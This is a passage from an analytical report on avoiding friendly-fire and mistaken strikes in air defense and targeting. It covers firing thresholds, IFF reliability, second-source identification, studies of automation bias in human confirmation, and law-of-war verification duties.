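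Holding fire is a safe default for most planned strikes. If the harm from waiting a day to recheck a building is rated 0.5 and the harm from striking the wrong building is rated 100, the strike should go ahead only when the probability that the target is right is above 0.995. The school in Minab would still have been there the next day, so waiting to recheck it was possible. A missile launcher that is about to drive away is a harder case, but the commander can rate the harm of losing it and raise or lower the threshold accordingly. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also favors stopping or asking when a system cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended.

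Waiting to fire can be deadly for a ship under missile attack, as the deaths aboard the USS Stark showed. Suppose we assign a harm of 100 to a missile hit on a ship with hundreds of people aboard, and 20 to shooting down a friendly jet with a crew of two. The threshold for firing is then a 0.17 probability that the target is a missile.

Such a low threshold is dangerous when friendly jets are returning. Suppose 5 missiles and 15 friendly aircraft are approaching. Before the crew looks at any identifying evidence, each contact has a 0.25 chance of being a missile, which is already above the threshold. The rule is then effectively "fire unless something shows that the contact is friendly", much like the one the cruiser Gettysburg was reportedly following in 2024.

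Even weak evidence can change the decision. If a contact's speed and route are twice as likely for a returning jet as for a missile, the probability that it is a missile falls from 0.25 to 0.14, and the crew should hold fire. A crew under attack therefore needs to check each contact, even if they have only seconds. If a gun or jammer near the ship could still stop the missile, the crew has more time, holding the first interceptor is less dangerous, and the threshold can be higher.

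Land batteries may face both situations at once. The Defense Science Board expected that Patriot units in future wars would have to defend against missiles and aircraft at the same time. A single default for the whole battery would then be wrong for some targets. A better rule would set the default for each track based on its path over several radar measurements, so that an object falling steeply toward a base gets a different default from one flying level. The low threshold should also expire at a set time unless a commander renews it, because returning aircraft may arrive just after the last missile.

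## Second sources of identification and what to do when they fail

Under a second-source rule, a crew may fire only if both the classifier and at least one other source indicate an enemy. The other source can be an IFF result, another unit's track, a flight plan or a different kind of sensor.

The rule can help a lot when attackers are rare. With 4,000 friendly objects per hostile one, only about a fifth of the example classifier's alarms were right. Suppose a second source confirms 95% of real attackers, wrongly confirms 1% of friends, and makes its errors independently of the classifier. About 96% of the alarms it confirms are then right, but the crew misses about 6% of attackers instead of 1%.

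The rule helps much less if the second source repeats the first one's mistakes or arrives too late. It also fails if the source can't distinguish between the possibilities the crew is worried about. For example, an encrypted IFF query can't tell an enemy bomber from an airliner, because neither will answer it.

### What a missing IFF reply means

An IFF system sends its query from a device called an interrogator. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that a target is friendly, as long as the system attaches the reply to the right track. In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes probably received a real military reply from the wrong aircraft.

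A missing reply is much weaker evidence because many faults can cause it. The transponder may have lost power, someone may have loaded the wrong code, or the interrogator may be broken.

Suppose 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer and no enemy ever answers. Silence is then 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, so it multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 20. If those odds start at 1 to 4,000, they rise to 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5%. A crew that fired at every silent contact would fire at 200 friends for each enemy.

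During a raid, the same silence is more informative. With 5 missiles and 15 friendly aircraft approaching, it raises the probability that a contact is a missile from 25% to 87%. But this depends on how well the IFF equipment is working at the time:

| Friends that fail to answer | Silence multiplies the odds by | Probability of "hostile", starting from 1 to 4,000 | Probability of "hostile", 5 missiles and 15 friends |
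|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% | 87% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.12% | 63% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.05% | 40% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.025% | 25% |

If the interrogator has failed, the crew gets no reply from any contact, so a missing reply is no evidence of whether a contact is friendly. A crew that doesn't know the interrogator has failed, as on the Gettysburg in 2024, may think a contact is almost certainly a missile when the odds are three to one that it is a friend.

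A crew can still reasonably count an aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query as a reason to fire if other evidence shows the aircraft is hostile. Beissner, a Raytheon manager quoted by Asia Times, said a fighter crew first relies on other units' sensors, then finds the aircraft on its own radar and sends an IFF query. Beissner included "lack of friend" among the things a crew needs before firing.

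### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

Mode 4, the encrypted mode that performed so badly in 2003, changed its code once a day, according to Aviation Today's *Raytheon Preparing Military Aircraft IFF Mode 5 Mandate Next June* (2019). A unit that loaded the wrong day's code could therefore get no reply from any friendly aircraft. Mode 5, its successor, changes the code every few seconds, according to Armada International.

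*Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes two other improvements. Transponders wait a random time before answering, so replies from aircraft flying close together don't overlap. Just before firing, a crew can also send a "lethal interrogation", which a transponder should answer even in standby. This protects a pilot who has left the transponder in standby, but it would not have saved the Tornado in 2003 if its transponder had no power.

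Early tests of Mode 5 produced false targets, swapped tracks and poor reliability, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*. In 2013, American and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties off the U.S. East Coast to check whether equipment from different services and countries worked together. Much of it did, but DOT&E found deficiencies in Patriot and Aegis, and both needed to make better use of lethal interrogation. Aegis could not join the exercise at first because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. The Navy later corrected the manuals.

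The National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by June 30, 2020. Work on the equipment has continued since then. Naval Today's *BAE Systems to upgrade IFF transponder under $30M US Navy deal* (2025) describes an updated transponder that will meet a newer standard, Mark XIIB. In July 2026 the Navy awarded another $24 million to continue redesigning an interrogator that has obsolete parts, according to LexLeader's *Navy Awards Contract for Continued AN/UPX-50 Redesign* (2026). Stickney reports in *NATO Selects ASELSAN to Integrate Secure Friend-or-Foe Identification Into MANPADS* that NATO has also chosen the Turkish company ASELSAN to add Mode 5 to shoulder-fired air defense missiles.

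NATO policy provides for national authorities to certify both the individual devices and the aircraft, ships or other platforms that carry them, according to DAAA's *AER(EP).P-18* (2025), an Italian military document. Certifying the platform matters because an interrogator can pass a bench test and still fail once engineers connect it to a ship's displays.

None of these announcements gives the share of friendly aircraft that fail to answer in service, which a crew would need to know to judge how likely an aircraft that doesn't answer is to be hostile. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 suggests the share isn't zero. People familiar with the initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might be responsible, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Both types of aircraft carry IFF,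 and there was no explanation of why it did not prevent the shots.

### Tracks from other units

A crew whose own IFF has failed may still learn from another unit that an aircraft is friendly. Units exchange tracks over data links such as Link 16, and the receiving system must match each incoming track to its own track of the same object. In 2003, Patriot software did not make that match for Nathan White's jet.

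An identification can also be lost in transmission. In the 2013 exercise, some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16 because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. DOT&E reports that analysts reconstructed the missing data afterward by a "complex and time-consuming" method, which a crew with a minute to decide could not use.

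Ships and radar planes using the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) send each other radar and IFF measurements, not just finished tracks, and a processor on each combines the measurements into one picture, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*. The combined picture can show an aircraft that one ship's radar has lost. But in tests reported in 2016, some messages did not reach every unit, so ships had inconsistent pictures that could affect their aim. DOT&E still considered the system effective overall.

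A combined picture also makes it hard to count independent sources. Three ships may show the same hostile symbol because three radars detected a missile, or because one operator mislabeled a jet and the network copied the label. To tell the difference, a crew needs to know who or what made the identification, and when.

### Safe corridors, flight plans and other sensors

After the 2003 shoot-downs, the Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors. A corridor doesn't require a working transponder, so it can protect an aircraft whose IFF has failed. But a damaged plane may be unable to follow it, and an enemy who learns the route can use it too. A defender with a misaligned display, like the Iranian crew in 2020, would see an aircraft outside its corridor when it was inside.

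The defenders also need the plan. On the night the Gettysburg fired at two jets, the carrier's air wing had a briefing on air defense, but not every unit involved had received it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The air and missile defense commander had not fully approved it either. Commanders then gave some of the jets new tasks in flight, so even a crew with the original plan would have had outdated information.

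A flight plan is better evidence when an aircraft matches it than when it doesn't. The same is true of airline timetables, since an airliner may be running late.

Unlike silence or a missing flight plan, other sensors can provide positive evidence of an attack. A radar elsewhere can confirm that an object is falling like a ballistic missile, and a camera may show that it has wings. But cameras need a clear view, and two sensors may be following different objects. A second sensor that detects nothing casts doubt on the track only if it was working and could have seen that part of the sky.

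### When two sources fail together

Suppose two sources each wrongly label a friend "hostile" 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same friend about once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01).

If a tenth of each source's errors come from a shared cause, that cause makes both wrong 0.1% of the time. Each source also makes separate errors 0.9% of the time, and these coincide in only 0.008% of cases. Both sources are therefore wrong about 0.108% of the time, or roughly 1 in 1,000. With 4,000 friendly objects per attacker, the number misidentified as hostile by both sources rises from 0.4 to about 4.

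Better equipment hardly helps unless it removes the shared cause of error. If engineers halved each source's independent error rate, the joint error rate would fall only from 0.108% to 0.102%. Adding a third source with the same weakness would still leave it at 0.1%.

Known cases contain several possible shared causes:

- **A copied track.** One unit's wrong label appears on every display in the network, where it looks like agreement.
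- **The same design.** In 2003, two Patriot batteries reported the same nonexistent missile.
- **A power failure on the aircraft.** The electrical fault suspected on the Tornado could have silenced both Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1.
- **A wrong reference direction.** If a radar and a camera take their alignment from the same faulty setting, they will agree on the wrong position.

Before counting two sources of identification as independent, a reviewer should trace each back to its sensor, power supply, software and operator. Testers can then disable or corrupt one shared component at a time and see which identifications change. Testing each source separately would not reveal that both depend on the same component.

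### Repairs to Navy ships since 2024

Public test results give only a partial picture of the Navy's repairs to Aegis since the Gettysburg incident. In March 2025, three months after the incident, testers tried Aegis on the USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as the Gettysburg. They found performance problems in both Aegis and CEC, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*. Mechanical and electrical trouble on the ship cut the test short.

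DOT&E judged a later version of the Aegis software "not currently operationally suitable" because of concerns about its reliability and availability. Tests still showed problems with the stability of the Aegis displays and the reliability of the main radar. DOT&E says it won't have the data to judge how well this series works in combat until the Navy finishes testing it, which the Navy expects to do in fiscal year 2027.

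These findings don't show that the IFF repairs failed. The public report does not say whether the problems on the Chosin affected identification, and the test may have come too early to include every repair. Military Embedded Systems reports that the Navy now gets fixes to ships at sea faster, though the main example was defense against drones.

Testing of CEC had also fallen behind. The Navy ran no operational tests of the Aegis version in fiscal year 2024, which ended less than three months before the Gettysburg incident. DOT&E reported that in December 2023, testers on another class of ship could not evaluate how CEC distributes data because a supporting unit's equipment failed.

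### Rules for degraded equipment

Crews will sometimes have to fight with faulty equipment, so commanders need to decide beforehand how each fault changes the firing rules.

Operators should be able to see which identification functions are working. For each track, the display should distinguish "no reply" from "no query sent" and "IFF unavailable". A crew can check the equipment by regularly querying an aircraft it knows is friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter. Several queries are better than one, because a fault that randomly blocks half of all replies has a 3% chance of going undetected in five queries. On the Gettysburg, with a clear fault warning, the new watch would have known that a missing reply was no reason to suspect a jet.

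When a function fails, the crew's authority to fire should narrow until someone has tested the repair. Without IFF, for example, the crew could fire only at contacts that another source positively identifies as attacking. Under this rule, the isolated Patriot battery in 2003 could not have fired at the Tornado based on its own classification and a missing IFF reply.

A cease-fire rule should name an officer who can stop the shooting, and a deputy for when that officer is busy or unreachable. Anyone who recognizes a friendly aircraft should be able to call an immediate halt, and the officer could then have 15 seconds to confirm or lift it. The halt should normally cover only the disputed track and similar ones, so that the crew can still shoot at a confirmed missile. The Navy already has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Air Force Times reports that commanders recognized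 the danger too late to use it that night. An immediate halt might have stopped the Gettysburg's second missile, and it would have protected the third jet during the almost five minutes without an order.

Units should also log near misses, including every case in which a system labels a known friend hostile and nobody fires. Someone outside the unit should have to answer each report and warn other users of the same equipment. In 2003, crews in Kuwait could have learned from such a log that a battery in Jordan was also seeing false missile tracks.

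People often know about these problems long before an investigation. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War of close calls caused by Patriot's classification and identification errors in automatic mode. The Army did not act on those reports. After the Gettysburg incident, investigators found that pilots' accounts had reached social media because the aircrew were upset that nobody was acting to prevent another one. A log that included the total number of IFF queries would also show how often friendly aircraft fail to answer.

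### The cost of tighter rules

After the second Patriot shoot-down in 2003, crews needed the Air Force's permission to fire. Hawley thought getting permission was often too slow for ballistic missiles. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one of Iraq's short-range rockets, so a request that took a minute would have left about 30 seconds for everything else.

A narrower restriction would have preserved more of the defense. Batteries could have kept authority to fire at an object that two different kinds of sensor showed falling on a ballistic path, since IFF adds little in that case. They would have needed permission to fire at anything else, including objects that only Patriot's own software classified as missiles.

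Even this rule would let some attackers through. If the second sensor is unavailable 10% of the time and the crew may never fire without it, one attacker in ten will arrive when the crew can't shoot. The share will be higher if the enemy jams the sensor first. Commanders may accept that risk over empty desert but not on a ship with hundreds of people aboard. If they allow an exception, they should specify in advance which threats it covers, who can invoke it and when it expires.

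## What human confirmation catches and what it misses

A person who must approve a shot is one more source of identification and, like any other source, helps only by catching the machine's errors. Military ethicists disagree about how often that happens, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Optimists expect recognition software to reduce mistakes and civilian deaths, while pessimists expect it to increase both.

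Experimenters look for both automation bias, the tendency to accept bad advice because a machine gave it, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice for the same reason. A reviewer needs to know the rate of both, because a crew that rejects every recommendation to fire will avoid shooting friendly forces but will also fail to stop missiles.

### How often people follow wrong advice

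Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave volunteers a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

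| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference. People changed their answers 67.9% of the time for a humanoid that talked and 65.1% for a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although it agreed or disagreed at random.

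The task tested memory more than recognition, and Holbrook and colleagues say it does not resemble real military procedures. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless. Those who gave in had been less confident, averaging about 50, compared with 66 for those who held firm. Deferring to a partner is reasonable for someone who is unsure and has no reason to think the partner is worse. The experiment is therefore most relevant to crews who do not know their system's error rate.

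Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defense. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of partly hidden aircraft and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

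Participants changed 23% of their answers. When the adviser was an AI, those who knew least about AI changed about 20%, those with a little knowledge 25%, and those who knew most 16%. People who had done well in practice rounds were less likely to change their minds. These figures include corrections of wrong answers, so they measure influence rather than error. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make a crew trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

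### Tests with soldiers and cadets

Military training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

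Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

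The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this is weak evidence that cadets distrust machines. The advice was right in only about half the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of the correct advice. More likely, the count includes trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. Measuring distrust would require separating those trials from the rest.

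The cadets took the survey voluntarily for a little course credit and typically finished in 12 minutes. They faced time pressure but no danger, fatigue or orders. Comparing them with the civilians cannot show that military training caused the difference between the groups, because the cadets had done much better in practice rounds and the civilians had taken part three years earlier.

The largest military experiment tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a rebuilt version of a real targeting system's interface. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), it found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. This is the closest of these studies to an actual targeting job, though participants'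 mistakes could not kill anyone. Reluctance to approve a strike that would kill civilians may also have little to do with algorithms. Attributing the same recommendations to a human analyst would help separate that reluctance from algorithm aversion.

How soldiers act on wrong advice is more useful evidence than what they say about machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from a robot or a human. Nobody in the robot group mentioned following it blindly, but people who defer without noticing would not report it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. This survey also measures attitudes, not the ability to catch an error.

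The results from Holbrook's volunteers and the Israeli personnel are compatible. People may defer to a machine when they are unsure what they saw, and resist it when they understand the case and dislike the consequences. A wrong label on a blurry radar track is more like the first situation. A crew's reluctance to kill civilians does not protect an airliner that everyone believes is a missile.

### When a person makes the machine's answer worse

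Adding a person can also reduce accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in medicine, business and other fields. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

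The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
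| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, and that people who are bad at it overrule the machine when it is right.

The same researchers later used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*), and found a similar pattern. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI did separate parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments might explain the improvement. The analysis leaves out ordinary classifiers, so the 2024 results are closer to target recognition.

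These findings are a reason to test a weapon's operator alone, the machine alone, and both together on the same cases. If the machine is much better at recognizing a vehicle in a radar image, a person checking the same image may only add errors. The person may still be better at finding out who is using the vehicle, so it would be more sensible to give them that task.

Average accuracy can mislead here because it counts every error equally. A person might reject several correct missile identifications for each friendly aircraft they save, which would lower average accuracy but make the system safer for pilots. The machine's advantage may also disappear in unfamiliar conditions. As with calibration, testers should report results separately for each type of object and each condition.

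### Army and Navy habits

Organizations can teach their people to rely on a machine more or less. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire unless someone stops them, but the two services used these functions differently.

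Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and Army training rewarded speed. The Navy preferred to have people decide. Several qualified sailors helped identify an aircraft, and they could identify it manually even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might not be working properly.

Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. The Navy's approach failed differently in 1988, when the crew of the Vincennes misread good data. The Navy's investigation found accurate altitude and IFF data on the tapes, but the crew had to work out from these that the aircraft was an airliner. Kahn and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they treat this as a case of people rejecting a correct machine identification.

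The paper appeared in November 2024, a month before the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy jets. People chose the targets, as the Navy's approach intended, but they treated a missing friendly reply as evidence of a missile when the ship's own equipment was at fault. The failure therefore can't be classed solely as a matter of trust in people or trust in machines.

The 1991 manual had a similar problem. It warned that IFF might be faulty, but told crews that if time was short and no correct reply arrived, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." It is not public whether the Gettysburg's crew trained with that instruction, but they reportedly had a rule that night to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly. Under either rule, an IFF failure could lead a crew to fire on a friendly contact, even if they had been taught to doubt the system.

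More broadly, the paper is right to recommend that organizations review their policies as the technology changes, and to warn that neither approach removes the risk of an accident. For a reviewer, this means examining what a person must do under the rules when information is missing, as well as whether the rules require a person at all.

### Reviewing a list of 1,000 targets

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. After human approval, the list would still contain 20 wrong targets if the reviewer caught 80% of the errors, and 70 if the reviewer accepted the software's choice in 70% of the wrong cases.

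The number of rejections does not show which reviewer is better. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Someone who rejects 30% of the list at random removes, on average, 30 wrong targets and 270 right ones. Of the 700 that remain, 70 are wrong, which is still 10%. A commander who sees 300 rejections might think the review is strict, even though it has not made the average target any more reliable. Comparing the share of wrong targets rejected with the share of right targets rejected shows how well a reviewer tells them apart.

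Time limits what a reviewer can find. At 20 seconds per target, one person can clear the list in about 5 hours and 33 minutes. That is the review time one Israeli officer reported for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues, in their West Point paper, think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. With 20 people working 12 hours each, the same list allows 14.4 minutes per target:

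20 people × 12 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 14.4 minutes

Fourteen minutes is enough to compare a current image with an old one and search a public map. It may not be enough to get an answer from another intelligence office. If each target needs half an hour of review, the staff must have about 42 people, take longer or strike fewer targets. A planner can do this calculation before the campaign to see whether the promised review is possible.

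A second reviewer would do more good by searching other sources than by checking the same file again. If each reviewer independently caught 80% of the errors, only four of the 100 wrong targets would get past both. But suppose 10 of the errors can't be detected from the file, because it contains an old record and nothing that contradicts it. The first reviewer catches 80 of the other 90. A second reviewer with the same skill and the same file catches about nine of the remaining 10 detectable errors and none of the undetectable ones, which leaves about 11 wrong targets.

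### Conditions for confirmation to count

The person confirming a target needs information the machine did not use. In the 2003 war, officers at one Patriot battery examined a track's flight data and held fire, and the pilot of the second F/A-18 survived. An operator who sees only the word "missile" and a score can do little except repeat the machine's classification. When the target is a building, the reviewer needs recent evidence of who uses it. A practical test is to check whether the information on the reviewer's screen would have exposed past errors.

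Operators also need enough time to use that information. Testers should measure how long the necessary checks take when operators are tired and several contacts are on the screen, then compare this with the time before the weapon must fire. If the checks take 40 seconds and the crew has 15, the crew cannot finish them before approving, even if the procedure requires them. The designers must then make the checks faster, have someone do them earlier or admit that the person is approving on trust.

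The person confirming a target must be able to refuse it without asking permission. If refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, the procedure favors approval. Commanders also discourage refusal if they judge staff by the number of targets they produce. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures that lead personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even if individual operators aren't biased. A log of refusals, and of what happened to the people who made them, would help a reviewer judge whether staff are actually free to refuse.

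Crews need practice with planted errors. Hawley reports that after the 2003 shoot-downs, the Defense Science Board called for Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises", problems the crew had not been warned about. Hawley wants trainees to work through hard cases that teach them when to trust the system and when to scrutinize it more.

Planted errors matter most when the machine is usually right. A research review cited in the West Point paper found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and an operator handles 50 a shift, the operator will see a wrong one about once every 20 shifts. Planting an error in each shift's training gives the operator regular practice and lets the unit measure performance.

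Measuring how often a crew catches planted errors requires a reasonable number of cases. If a crew catches 80 of 100 independent errors, its true rate is plausibly between roughly 72% and 88%. The test should also include correct recommendations that look suspicious, because crews who expect a trick may start rejecting real attacks. The test must use a simulator or recorded data, with no connection to a live weapon.

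The system should not fire unless the operator approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. In 2003, an order meant only to ready the Patriot launchers caused a shot because the system was in automatic mode. Approval should require a deliberate action for a specific track, and it should lapse if the track's identity or path changes. However, an attacker will get through whenever the operator cannot respond, so a unit facing a mass missile attack may not be able to require approval for every target.

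### Showing the score and judging first

A confidence score could help a reviewer spend more time on doubtful cases. But a reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 may stop looking, even if nobody has corrected the score for the share of friendly objects in the area. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were more likely to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, even though its advice was no better.

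To help the operator judge an answer, a display could instead show the test record for similar cases, such as "12 of 200 answers like this were wrong", and warn if the input is unlike the training data. The record would be misleading unless the test cases resembled the one on the screen, and operators would need training to interpret it under pressure.

Evidence on whether it helps for the AI to explain its answers is mixed. Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance more when it explained its answers, and in the Israeli experiments explanations made people less averse to the system. But an explanation that makes people accept more recommendations is useful only if they still reject the wrong ones. Testers should compare crews with and without explanations on the same planted errors.

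Another option is to have the person make an identification before seeing the machine's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which accuracy fell steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that judging first reduces this drop. But Holbrook's participants also judged first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed, so recording a first answer does not help much if the person can drop it without anyone noticing.

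It helps more if a disagreement triggers another check. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time, the machine is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible labels. Out of 1,000 cases:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 855 |
| Only the machine right | 95 |
| Only the person right | 45 |
| Both wrong | 5 |

If the person always has the final say, 100 cases end up wrong, compared with 50 if the machine does. If the 140 disagreements go to someone who has new evidence and resolves them correctly, five cases end up wrong. The benefit comes from treating disagreement as a warning, and it shrinks if the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes.

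Judging a target before seeing the software's label takes time and is sometimes impossible. Nobody can search thousands of square miles of imagery by eye, but the software can pick out candidates, show the reviewer each image unlabeled, and reveal its label afterward. In air defense, an operator might have time to judge speed and altitude before seeing "missile" on the screen, but not during a raid with many contacts.

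### Should a person approve every shot?

Human approval helps because a person may know things a classifier was never designed to notice, such as that a returning jet has lost its radio, an airliner left late, or a naval building has become a school. A person can also stop after one strange result, as officers at one Patriot battery did after Nathan White's death in 2003, while faulty software may repeat the same mistake on every similar target. Requiring approval also means that a specific person must be willing to make the decision and explain it.

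People have shown some reluctance to kill even in simulations. Holbrook's participants were less likely to change their minds about a target they had first judged civilian than about one they had first judged hostile. That reluctance is a useful safeguard, and a fully automatic system would have something similar only if its designers built it in.

One argument against requiring human approval in fast missile defense is that the operator may not have time to approve every shot. If 20 missiles arrive within two minutes and one operator needs 10 seconds for each, the operator can approve only 12 shots. The other eight missiles get no response, even if every identification is correct. The operator may also have nothing to consult in those 10 seconds except the computer's own classification. Approval then delays the shot, and the operator catches few errors but takes the blame for the ones missed.

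*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Both people who want to slow the machines down and people who want to remove the approval step can accept this argument against relying on approval alone.

The better choice depends partly on how many of the system's alarms are false. Suppose a person catches 60% of wrong alarms, but the delay lets 10% of real attackers through. Count a wrong shot as 100 units of harm and a missed attacker as 20, as in the earlier threshold example. For 100 alarms:

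| Real attackers | Friends | Harm prevented by approval | Harm caused by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4,800 | 40 |
| 95 | 5 | 300 | 190 |
| 99 | 1 | 60 | 198 |

With these numbers, approval is worthwhile if more than about 3% of the alarms are friendly aircraft. On a ship where a missile could kill hundreds of people, the harms might be 20 for a wrong shot and 100 for a missed attacker. Approval would then be worthwhile only if more than about 45% of the alarms were false. Better training could change both thresholds by helping the person catch more errors or decide faster. The calculation leaves out the value of having a responsible person make the decision, which many people consider a reason for approval in itself.

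Drawing on 35 years of work with Patriot, Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in correctly during a rare emergency. They lose track of the situation, lose practice at doing the task themselves and take longer to notice that something is wrong. He concludes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". He writes that the official requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

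This criticism applies most strongly to automatic mode, where the operator only watches and can veto. A semi-automatic system involves a person in every shot, but if its recommendations are nearly always right, pressing the button can become as routine as watching. Hawley warns that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job.

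Hawley still accepts automatic defense against a mass missile attack, and warns that operators who distrust the system too much could hold it back when it is needed. Patriot's automatic mode was flawed because it was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

Commanders could add such points by making more of the decisions in the hours before an attack. They could limit automatic fire to objects on a ballistic path, within a defined area and for a set time, and require individual approval for everything else. They would still rely on the software to tell a falling missile from a descending jet, a distinction Patriot failed to make in 2003. But they would have time to examine the software's test results, check the routes of friendly aircraft and reject a setting that put those aircraft at risk.

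## What law and policy require

The law of armed conflict protects civilians from mistaken attacks but gives soldiers very little protection from their own side. For that protection, soldiers depend mainly on weapons safety policy and on rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may fire. A reviewer has to check a firing rule against both, because a rule that satisfies one may fail the other.

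### The duty to verify and the presumption in case of doubt

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Britain and several other states interpret "feasible" as whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

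If doubt remains about a person's status, Article 50 counts them as a civilian. Article 52 likewise requires attackers to presume, in cases of doubt, that a building normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, is not in military use.

The presumption applies only when someone has a doubt. Staff who trusted the outdated record of the school in Minab may have had none, so the duty to verify mattered more there. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty describes as a slightly less demanding standard.

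The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts some of its rules as customary law, which binds all states. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected a presumption of civilian status until July 2023, when the Pentagon revised it to direct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain is bound by the protocol but declared that the presumption about people applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

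### Can doubt be a number?

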